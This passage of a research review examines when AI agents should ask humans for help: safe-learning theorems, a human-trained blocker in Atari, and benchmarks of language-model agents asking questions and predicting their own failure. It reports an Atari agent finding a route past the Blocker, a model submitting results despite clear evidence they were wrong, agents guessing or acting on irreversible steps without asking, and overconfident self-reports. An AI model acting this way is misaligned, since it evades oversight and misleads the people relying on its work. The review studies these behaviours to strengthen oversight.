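The positive theorem also requires that the mentor's policy be learnable. The agent must know a family of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the family must be simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. A finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a good learner, is enough. A finite VC dimension, which limits how many inputs the policies can label in every possible way, is also enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places. The patchwork in the negative proof meets neither requirement, because longer runs include more and more sections whose answers can follow any pattern.

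Under these conditions, a fairly simple algorithm succeeds. At each step, it does the following:

1. It picks one of the candidate policies, favoring those that have agreed with the mentor so far, and looks up the action that this policy proposes.
2. It searches its earlier questions for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is close enough, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and stores the answer.

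The algorithm also asks the mentor at random steps, even in familiar situations, and lowers the weight of every candidate policy that disagrees with the answer. These random questions limit the number of mistakes. The distance check limits the harm from each mistake, since a nearby answer is worse than the right one by at most L times the distance. With suitable settings, the number of mistakes times the maximum harm from each approaches zero as the run gets longer.

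The general theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but Plaut and colleagues also prove a special case with explicit ones. In this case, the input is a single number on a line, and the mentor's action changes at only a few points. For example, a driver might brake whenever the car ahead is closer than a certain distance. The algorithm divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each interval it encounters, and then reuses the answer. When it has used an interval many times, it splits the interval in half. It keeps the old answer for the half that contains the earlier question, and asks again only if an input falls in the other half.

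If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the algorithm starts with intervals of length 1/g, it asks at most 5g questions. Its regret is at most 2LKT/g², where K is the number of stretches of the line with a constant answer. The driver's rule has K = 2. With L = 1 and a million steps, this gives:

| Maximum number of questions | Maximum added chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 4% |
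| 25,000 | 16% |

Halving the number of questions quadruples the bound on the risk. The true risk may be much lower than the bound, but 100,000 questions is a lot for a rule with one threshold.

Local generalization is the harder condition to check. Plaut and colleagues prove that without it, asking on a vanishing share of steps again makes catastrophe nearly certain, even if the mentor's policy is simple. In the proof, the mentor acts differently in one small section, where a single wrong action is fatal, and an agent that asks rarely will probably never ask there. Something similar could happen to an agent that issues computer commands. Two commands can differ by one character and have very different effects, so an agent that measured similarity by spelling would reuse an answer where it should ask.

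### What a fixed budget can guarantee

The special case also works with a budget fixed in advance if the length of the run is known. The person in charge sets g to one fifth of the number of questions available and then calculates the bound on the risk. To keep the same bound on a run 100 times as long, they need ten times as many questions.

In the general case, the theorem limits only the expected number of questions. Plaut and colleagues show that a hard cap is also possible. If the agent asks at most q questions on average over T steps, the cap can be set at √(qT) questions. This adds at most √(q/T) to the regret, because the agent seldom reaches the cap.

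With one-dimensional inputs, the average number of questions grows as T^(5/6), which is 100,000 in a million steps, ignoring constant factors. The cap is then about 316,000, and it could raise the chance of catastrophe by as much as 32 percentage points. This maximum increase falls below 10 points only in runs of more than a trillion steps.

The guarantee therefore covers a budget that grows with the length of the run, but not a fixed one like Torrey and Taylor's 1,000 pieces of advice. A fixed budget's share of the run shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, so the negative theorem applies to it.

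It also matters what the agent does once it can no longer ask. A student in an action-advising experiment continues alone, as does the capped agent in the proof. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act and receive zero reward. Acting can earn at most one point and can lose any amount. They prove that if inputs can be extreme enough, an agent that always acts on the first one has an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm acts only on sufficiently familiar inputs, and stops acting in regions where its results so far show that acting is harmful. If every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can learn safely, and the best policy is never to act.

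This suggests that an agent with a budget of questions should stop when it has used them all and the situation is unfamiliar. Stopping only works where doing nothing is safe. It may be safe to leave an email unsent, but it isn't safe to stop a car in the middle of an intersection.

### Earning reward without restarts

An agent with a job to do must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), studies an agent that earns reward in an environment that it cannot restart and that may contain states it cannot leave. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting point. Suppose the mentor's first action leads to a state that gives one point per step forever, and the agent's leads to a state that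 gives nothing. The agent then falls one point further behind at every later step. A comparison that started from the agent's bad state would not show this loss, because the mentor would earn nothing from there either.

They prove that any algorithm with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. In the proof, the catastrophe to avoid is a departure from the states the mentor would have reached. If the total chance of such a departure is small, the agent spends nearly all its time in the kinds of states the mentor would have been in, and mostly takes actions as good as the mentor's. The guarantee is therefore relative to the mentor's performance, which may be far from optimal.

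The weakness is how quickly the bounds grow with T. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, both the number of questions and the lost reward grow at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants.

| Dimensions (n) | Questions in a million steps | Steps before the share of questions falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 316,000 | 1 trillion |
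| 10 | 534,000 | 10^22 |

With ten dimensions, an agent that runs for a million steps asks for help on more than half of them. Under the algorithm's settings, questions at random times alone reach that number, and the agent also asks whenever a state is unfamiliar. The bound on lost reward is equally weak, because the mentor could earn at most a million points in total.

The agent has to ask so many questions because the answers must cover the whole space. Ten evenly spaced points cover a line, but the same spacing takes 100 points on a square and 10 billion in ten dimensions. Describing the files, instructions and tool results that a language-model agent sees would probably take far more than ten numbers.

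Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large n and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to compute distances between states perfectly, which they liken to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. They suggest giving the agent existing data at the start, which would eliminate many of its questions. This would suit language-model agents, which are trained before deployment, but nobody has proved how much it would help.

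Kosoy's earlier result needs far fewer questions over long runs, because the number of decisions handed to the advisor grows only as the fourth root of the planning horizon. For a million steps, that is about 32 decisions, ignoring constant factors. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true, and discards those that become improbable. It acts alone only if every remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor might take the same action. Such an action is safe because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap.

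However, the factors that multiply the fourth root are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who picks the best action at least 10% of the time, they raise the 32 to about 13,500. With 100 hypotheses, they raise it to about 720,000. The number of states must also be finite, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow states that never repeat exactly.

### A person who blocked every dangerous action

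Before most of these proofs, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested the most cautious arrangement, in which a person watches every step, in *Trial without Error* (2017). They trained programs on three Atari games. The outcomes they declared catastrophic were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

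For about the first 4.5 hours of training, a researcher watched a slowed-down game and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. Each time, a safe action replaced the blocked one and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it did the blocking for the next 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

There were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and the programs still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame without oversight to 0.0001. Multiplying the chances of surviving each frame shows that a program with the lower rate has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 frames, even though a fiftyfold reduction would be a great success by the measure that Torrey and Taylor used.

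An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed more seriously. The game has a loophole: dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and collect more points than it would on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to stop this, presumably because it had been trained on too few similar examples, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight.

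Saunders and colleagues then searched the 20,000 training frames for errors in the human labels, corrected them in 20 minutes and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20. A few careless labels had led to many deaths because the program kept trying actions until it found one that the Blocker wrongly allowed.

In a comparison condition, programs that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but were not blocked from causing it, never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after a program had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. As it kept training without new catastrophes, it lost what it had learned about avoiding them. Attempts at catastrophic actions stopped completely only when the researchers switched off both further learning and random choice. Plaut and colleagues' agents store the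 mentor's answers, so they do not forget in this way.

The human labor needed is the time per observation, times the number of observations per catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes in the training set. In Pong, this was

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours.

After the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which walking off a ledge is fatal and many ledges are hard to reach. As with correcting mistakes in Pac-Man, a person has to watch a better agent for longer to make each useful intervention.

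The task was also easier than most real oversight. Every catastrophe could be avoided at the last moment, so the person only had to recognize imminent danger and needed no skill at the game. Recognizing a mistake that becomes fatal hundreds of steps later would require much more understanding.

Saunders and colleagues proposed that the person could rest while the agent was far from danger or in familiar territory. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, later developed an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. It asks for help only when necessary. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second program to decide when to interrupt a learning robot, which correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

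### Where to spend attention when safety is the goal

Under a safety objective, the value of a question is how much it reduces the chance of catastrophe. As with advice in Pac-Man, this is the chance of a mistake times its severity, except that only irreversible harm counts. A small chance of destroying the only copy of a file therefore deserves attention, but a mistake that wastes an hour of the agent's work no longer does.

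Estimating that chance is harder than estimating state importance. A Pac-Man teacher learns that a junction is dangerous because ghosts catch it there many times during training. In a single run, there may be no such experience to draw on, and the agent's Q-values cannot reflect a disaster it has never encountered. The proofs therefore use unfamiliarity as the main signal, although it was a poor one in most of the Pac-Man tests.

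An example shows how much depends on the signal. Suppose that 50 of a job's 1,000 steps each carry a 2% risk of catastrophe, the other steps carry none, and an answer from the overseer at a risky step removes the risk from that step. Without help, the agent has a 36% chance of finishing safely.

| Steps on which the agent asks | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 50 at random | 38% |
| 45 of the 50 dangerous steps | 90% |
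| All 50 dangerous steps and 150 harmless ones | 100% |

Asking at random barely helps here, and early advising would do no better if the dangerous steps were spread evenly over the job. Missing five dangerous steps lowers safety by ten percentage points, while 150 false alarms take up only the person's attention. Saunders and colleagues therefore require that a method for deciding when to call the person never miss a new kind of catastrophe. An overseer with a limited budget can tolerate false alarms only if enough questions remain for the dangerous steps near the end.

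In Plaut and colleagues' models, extra help also does no harm in itself. In the maze and driving experiments, too much advice left students with too little practice of their own, but Plaut and colleagues' agents learn only from the mentor's answers and are judged against the mentor's performance. An agent that asked on every step would therefore have zero regret, and the only reason to ask less is that answering takes up the mentor's attention. Kosoy instead measures regret against the best possible policy, so an agent that always delegated could do badly if its advisor was safe but otherwise mediocre.

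## Tests of language-model agents that can ask a limited number of questions

The agents in those proofs start with very little information, so they need thousands of answers. A language-model agent can already write a database query or repair a program. It usually lacks only a few facts about what a particular person wants, which it could get by asking a few questions. Researchers test this by removing facts from a task, giving the agent a way to ask for them, and recording how often it asks and how often it succeeds.

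### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh et al., 2026) presents such a test, built from 300 existing tasks. In half of them, the agent has to change a large body of software, and in the other half it has to turn an English question into a database query. Annotators put three to five gaps into each task by removing necessary facts, making requests ambiguous or adding contradictions. For example, one task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of how quick a stop has to be.

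The agent can ask questions of a simulated human, a language model that has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets one of the gaps, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise, it receives "irrelevant question". Vague questions get no answer, and a question that covers several gaps gets at most one.

Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if agents that could not ask almost never solved it (at most 5% of the time) and at least one model did well once it had all the answers. An agent therefore has to find every gap to succeed. The main measure of success is Pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three runs. The first results, from April 2026, were poor:

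| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, agent chooses when to ask | Software tasks, all facts given | Software tasks, agent chooses when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |

A fuller table in the same paper puts Claude Opus 4.6 slightly differently, at 39% on database tasks and 9% on software.

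Giving agents a way to ask questions was not sufficient. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged 1.0 question per database task, but these tasks have an average of four gaps, so it had almost no chance of success. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per software task, which would have been enough, but only 28% of them targeted a gap.

To score the questions themselves, Elfeki and colleagues combine two shares. Precision P is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall R is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. Their score, Ask-F1, is

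2 × P × R / (P + R).

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for a score of 14.5%. An agent therefore can't get a high score by asking about everything.

However, Ask-F1 treats useless questions and unresolved gaps as equally bad. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks a single question, which resolves one gap. Another asks 16 questions and resolves all four. Both score 40%, but only the second can complete the task. Ask-F1 doesn't account for how valuable the person's time is or how much harm a wrong result would do, which determine whether the second agent's 12 useless questions were justified.

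An agent also can't identify everything it needs to ask at the start. In one experiment with database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task description and ask questions. Most gaps became visible only when the agent looked at the tables and business rules. Early advising, which did surprisingly well in some of the games, would waste most of the questions here.

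Agents that noticed a gap did not always ask about it either. Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on false beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes submitted a result despite clear evidence that it was wrong. It did so in 8 of the 20 database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented facts while free to ask questions.

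### Training and instructing agents to ask

Elfeki and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about an unresolved gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also gained points equal to the share of gaps it had found. The reward did not depend on whether the model solved the task.

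These numbers set an implicit price on the person's attention. With four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end. Asking therefore pays whenever the chance of hitting a new gap is above

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.55) ≈ 15%.

A model that learned this reward perfectly would ask up to about six questions for each useful answer. Someone with less time to answer questions could raise the penalty for useless ones. At 0.55 points per useless question, asking would increase the expected reward only if the chance of a useful answer were above 50%.

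Training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, according to *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the research. Success rates also rose. A model trained only on database tasks asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about recognizing missing information. But each area had only 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks, all with gaps made to the same specification. Every task also had at least three gaps, so the experiment did not measure how often the trained model would ask questions when the instructions were complete.

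Changing an agent's instructions and tools can also have a large effect. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial programming agents, which surround a model with their own tools and standing instructions. With its default instructions, OpenAI's Codex asked 0.5 questions per attempt and had a Pass@3 of 7%. After they added a separate tool for asking and told the agent that it must ask and would fail otherwise, Codex asked 4.7 questions per attempt and solved 53% of the tasks.

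Similar changes raised Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. It responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code than to strong demands that it ask. An overseer who finds wording that works for one agent therefore has to retest it on the next. The Codex result also means that part of the failure in default use came from the agent's setup, not from an inability to recognize gaps.

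### The ranking in December 2026

Agents have improved a great deal since April. On December 5, 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed these scores, among others:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 65.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 4.33 |

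Scale Labs does not label the ranked column, and the text above it still describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with a Pass@3 of 24%. The column is almost certainly Pass@3. Most scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, such as 239 for the leader, and the printed margins of error are the right size for a proportion of 300 tasks. The weakest models also score nearly the same as they did on Pass@3 in the paper, where GPT-5.3 Codex had a Pass@3 of 4% but an Ask-F1 of 28%.

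Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 24 to 38 although it is the same model, so its current score must come from a different run or setup. Comparing April's scores with December's would therefore exaggerate progress. In the current ranking, the best score is still about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6. The models behind the leader are also catching up quickly. On October 22, Scale Labs listed the same model in first place, but the second-place score was only 66.89, more than ten points lower than in December.

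A doubled Pass@3 does not require agents to be twice as good at noticing gaps. Suppose that every task has four gaps, that the agent finds each one independently with the same probability, and that it always succeeds once it has all the answers:

| Chance of finding each gap | Finds all four in one run | Does so in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 15% | 38% |
| 80% | 41% | 79% |
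| 90% | 66% | 96% |

The first row uses Claude Opus 4.6's recall on database tasks in April and reproduces its Pass@3 of 38% on those tasks. Raising recall from 62% to 80% per gap is then enough to reach the top of the December ranking. The middle column also matters to an overseer, who usually gets one attempt. An agent with a Pass@3 of 80% could have an average single-run success rate anywhere from about 41% to 80%, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

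The ranking does not show how many questions the new top-ranked models asked. They must have found all the gaps in most tasks, but an agent could do this with four well-chosen questions or with forty. Scale Labs reports Ask-F1 only for the older models.

### Budgets of one to three questions

HiL-Bench penalizes useless questions in one of its scores but does not stop an agent from asking them. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues tested hard limits on questions. Eight language models handled requests in retail, air travel, telecommunications and online shopping. A simulated user began with a general request and gave details only when asked.

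They calculated the attention cost of each question as follows:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10).

Here r (0 to 20) is how easy the question is to read and answer, and v (0 to 10) is how much it was worth asking. A language model assigns both scores without seeing the user's reply or the outcome. A question gets a high v only if the task needs the answer, the user can give it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up.

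A question with r = 16 and v = 8 counts as 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. Suppose the agent asks a customer with only one order to confirm which order they mean. If that question is just as easy to read but has v = 1, it counts as 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 units.

Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they judged one conversation more tiring, it had the higher calculated burden 75% of the time. The value score alone did almost as well, at 74%, so most of the formula's advantage over a simple count comes from accounting for pointless questions. The annotators read other people's conversations, and nobody measured how tired users became in their own.

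Without a limit, the agents earned an average of 49.4 points out of 100 for their work. Budgets had these effects:

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Reward | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |

The fourth column makes the budgets look better than they are because it includes the roughly 35 points that agents earned without asking anything. Agents limited to a single question gain only half of the points that asking questions can add.

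The later questions were still less useful than the earlier ones. The questions that a three-question budget removed had added about 1.8 points per unit of attention, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions. A three-question budget is therefore worthwhile for a user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention.

Asking the agents to be sparing reduced attention cost by 16%, much less than a hard limit did. Together with the Codex results, this suggests that instructions can make a reluctant agent ask more questions but don't reliably keep questions within a budget.

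How often a model asks does not predict how much it gains. In the telecommunications tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over never asking, or about one point per question. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points, or about 20 per question. Skill at the task does not predict the gain either. Grok 4.3 earned the second-highest reward without asking but ranked sixth of eight in gain per unit of cost.

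The best budget therefore depends on the model. When one unit of attention was valued at three points, the three models that were best at asking did best with a budget of two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. The weaker askers wasted extra questions in these tests, so an agent's need for more help may not be a good reason to give it a larger budget.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule meant to calculate the value of each question. The agent listed several interpretations of what the user might want, estimated the probability of each, and asked a question when its answer was likely to make the agent much surer of one of them. Under the same budgets, the agent scored 4.5 points lower with this rule than when the model chose its own questions. The rule's estimates did not correlate with the judged value of the questions it approved. Like Ask Uncertain in Pac-Man,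 the rule does not account for how much an answer would improve the result.

The right number of questions also depends on how much information only the user has. On research tasks, the simulated user held 2 to 20 useful clues, and budgets of one to eight questions reduced attention cost by only 16% and reward by 3.1 points. In HiL-Bench, a budget of three would make every task with four or five gaps practically impossible, because each question can resolve only one gap. In the customer-service tests, each message counted as one question but contained about two on average, so the budgets were less strict than they sound.

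### Checking questions against earlier answers

An agent can save part of its budget by not asking for information it already has. Zhang and colleagues added a review step in which the same model checks each proposed question against a record of everything the user has said and a summary of the task so far. The model can then approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it.

At the same budgets, this reduced attention cost by a further 13% and reward by 0.8 points. The review removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable ones. Without the record and the summary, it removed both kinds about equally often and lowered the reward, so telling a model to reconsider its question was not enough without the record.

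*Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) applied the same idea to Atari games. The student trained a network to imitate the advice it had received, reused that advice in familiar states, and used its budget on unfamiliar ones. Both methods risk reusing an answer where it does not apply. The review step made this mistake in the shopping tasks, where it treated options listed on a product page as the customer's choices and then blocked questions that the agent should have asked.

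Asking too few questions was a bigger problem in those tasks than asking too many. Customers had an average of 7.1 unstated requirements, and even agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of them. A measure that scores only the questions an agent asks cannot detect when it asks too few.

### When an answer arrives

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this by removing one piece of information from each task and supplying it at a chosen point, whether or not the agent would have asked for it. The table gives Pass@3 on tasks of 6 to 20 actions. An agent with a missing goal does not know what to produce, and an agent with a missing input does not know which data to use.

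| When the answer arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An answer about the goal lost about three quarters of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through the task. Answers about inputs were less valuable at first and lost their value more slowly. Very late answers about inputs may have done harm, but each result rests on at most 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences are weak evidence.

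Agents that could choose when to ask did so too late. In a separate test on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now about a year old, and the rise in HiL-Bench scores suggests that newer ones may do better.

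These results seem to conflict with HiL-Bench, where agents could not find most gaps until they had explored. An agent can satisfy both requirements by reading the relevant files and data, then asking its questions before changing anything. Reading takes time but does not commit the agent to a wrong interpretation.

### What these tests leave out

The simulated humans are unusually good advisers. In HiL-Bench, every answer comes from a list of correct ones, so the chance that a well-aimed question gets useful advice (η in the BabyAI formula) is close to 1. A real person may not know the answer, misread the question, reply an hour later or have several agents waiting at once. The results therefore probably overstate the benefits of asking less reliable advisers.

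How much information simulated users reveal can change a result. With GPT-6 Astra and a budget of one question, Zhang and colleagues' review step raised the reward by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when users followed their original instructions.

The tests also concentrate on questions about missing information. Many of the questions an overseer cares about are requests for permission, where the agent knows all the facts but should not act alone. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates the two kinds of question. In one pair of scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent can either move a file to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The request is missing no information, but permanent deletion gives the agent more reason to check with the user.

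Pochampally tested ten models on 156 such scenarios. Models were 17 to 63 percentage points less willing, depending on the model, to take an action without asking when it could not be undone. But every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of this difference may be harmless, since an agent working on its own might choose a safer action that needs no permission. Still, an overseer cannot rely on a model's answer about whether it would ask.

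Requests for permission are harder to score than requests for missing information because people disagree about when permission is necessary. The three annotators in *DelegationBench* all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. HiL-Bench avoids such disputes by requiring exactly one correct answer for every missing piece of information.

Finally, most of these scores measure whether the agent completed the task, which can reward guessing. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents used websites to select items that a person had referred to, sometimes ambiguously. Reviewers examined 78 successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 of them, the agent made its choice while the request was still open to at least two interpretations that required different choices. It had received a clarifying answer in only three. An overseer who saw only the success rate could wrongly conclude that these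 agents knew when they could act without asking.

HiL-Bench largely prevents lucky guesses, but it counts all failures equally, whether a query returns the wrong number of pit stops or a software change would destroy customer records. The training reward has the same limitation, since it gives 0.3 points for a question about a date format and would give the same for one that prevented the loss of a database.

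## Measurements of whether agents can predict their own failures

The tests in the previous section mostly measured whether an agent notices that it lacks information. An agent can also have all the information it needs and still do the job badly. If it expects to succeed, it won't ask for help, and an overseer who waits for questions won't learn that anything is wrong. The Pac-Man teacher could catch such mistakes because it watched every state.

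### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence can be accurate in two ways. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance, and likewise for other percentages. It discriminates well if it gives higher chances to the tasks it will complete than to the ones it will fail. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on 50:

| | Confidence on successes | Confidence on failures | Calibration | Discrimination |
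|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | Perfect | None |
| Agent B | 95% | 85% | Poor | Perfect |

Agent A shows why good calibration is not enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that always predicting the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which tasks will fail. An overseer with time to check 50 of A's tasks would have to pick them at random and would find about 25 of its failures. The same overseer would find all of B's failures by checking the 50 tasks on which B is least confident.

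But under a rule such as "ask if your confidence is below 70%", A would ask every time and B would never ask. A fixed threshold therefore requires good calibration as well as good discrimination, which is all that a fixed number of checks requires.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

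### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both properties on 100 difficult software tasks. Three models wrote the code, and a second copy of each model estimated the chance that the code would pass the tests. This copy could read the files but could not run anything. It gave estimates before the work started, at three points during the work, and after seeing the finished code. In one variation, it was told to look for bugs in the finished code before estimating.

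Each cell in the last three columns shows the average predicted success rate, followed by the AUROC.

| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

Every average predicted chance of success was far too high, and predictions made after the work distinguished successes from failures at a rate close to chance. Seeing the finished code seemed to make this discrimination slightly worse. In one case, the model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might have the exact name of a browser setting wrong. After reading code that looked plausible, it gave 82%, and the code failed. However, with only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC are too small to show when it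 is best to ask for a prediction. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC after the work runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so its predictions may have had modest discrimination.

Agents' confidence estimates during a task were also poor predictors of failure. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, with drops on 97% of tasks. But it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points), so an overseer who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted both kinds. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, with an AUROC of 0.64 from the halfway point, although this rests on only 22 successful tasks.

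The same agent can therefore ask about nearly everything or very little, depending on when it makes its estimate. With a 70% threshold, Claude Opus 4.5 would have asked for help on most tasks at the three-quarter mark, when its average estimate was 17%. Once the code was finished, its average estimate had risen back to 61%.

### What a 70% threshold would miss

A threshold for asking can be based on how much the overseer loses from a failure and from a question. Suppose the overseer loses 10 points from an unnoticed failure and 3 from a question, and asking always prevents the failure. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 30%, so the agent should ask when its confidence in success is below 70%.

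An agent that estimated its chance of success at 77%, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate, would expect to lose 0.23 × 10 = 2.3 points by not asking. It would lose more points by asking, so it would continue without help. At the actual success rate of 22%, the expected loss from not asking is 7.8 points.

Kaddour and colleagues counted how many failed tasks received a success estimate of 70% or more after the work was done. Across the three models, this share was 72% with ordinary review and 45% when the reviewer had to look for bugs. Under the 70% rule, about the same shares of failures would never reach the overseer.

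An overseer who checked 28% of all tasks at random would also miss 72 of every 100 failures on average. The 70% rule improves on random checks only if it flags a smaller share of the successes than of the failures. Discrimination is near chance, so the difference between those shares is probably small.

Looking for bugs has the same complication. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on successful ones, so the overseer would see more failures mainly because the agent asked more often. For the other two models, estimates fell further on failures than on successes (18 points against 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 16 against 8 for Claude Opus 4.5). This suggests the search found real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave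 it 25% after noticing that another function would still leave out the new field, and the code did fail. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, which is still cheap compared with a person's time.

### Reasonable decisions based on inflated estimates

An agent might ask for help too rarely because its estimates of its own success are wrong or because it ignores them. To separate these explanations, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python functions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Correct code earned $1 and incorrect code cost $1. Before deciding whether to accept each contract, the model stated its chance of success. Overall, half the tasks were ones that all the models could solve and half were ones that none could, so accepting every contract would break even on average.

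The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. Nearly all the decisions fit a simple rule, which was to accept a contract if the model's stated chance of success was above some threshold and otherwise decline. But the estimates were too high. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80%, its expected gain from a contract is 0.8 − 0.2 = $0.60 by that estimate. If its true chance is 50%, it gains nothing on average. Telling such a model to weigh the costs more carefully would not help much, because it already weighs them and the error is in its estimates.

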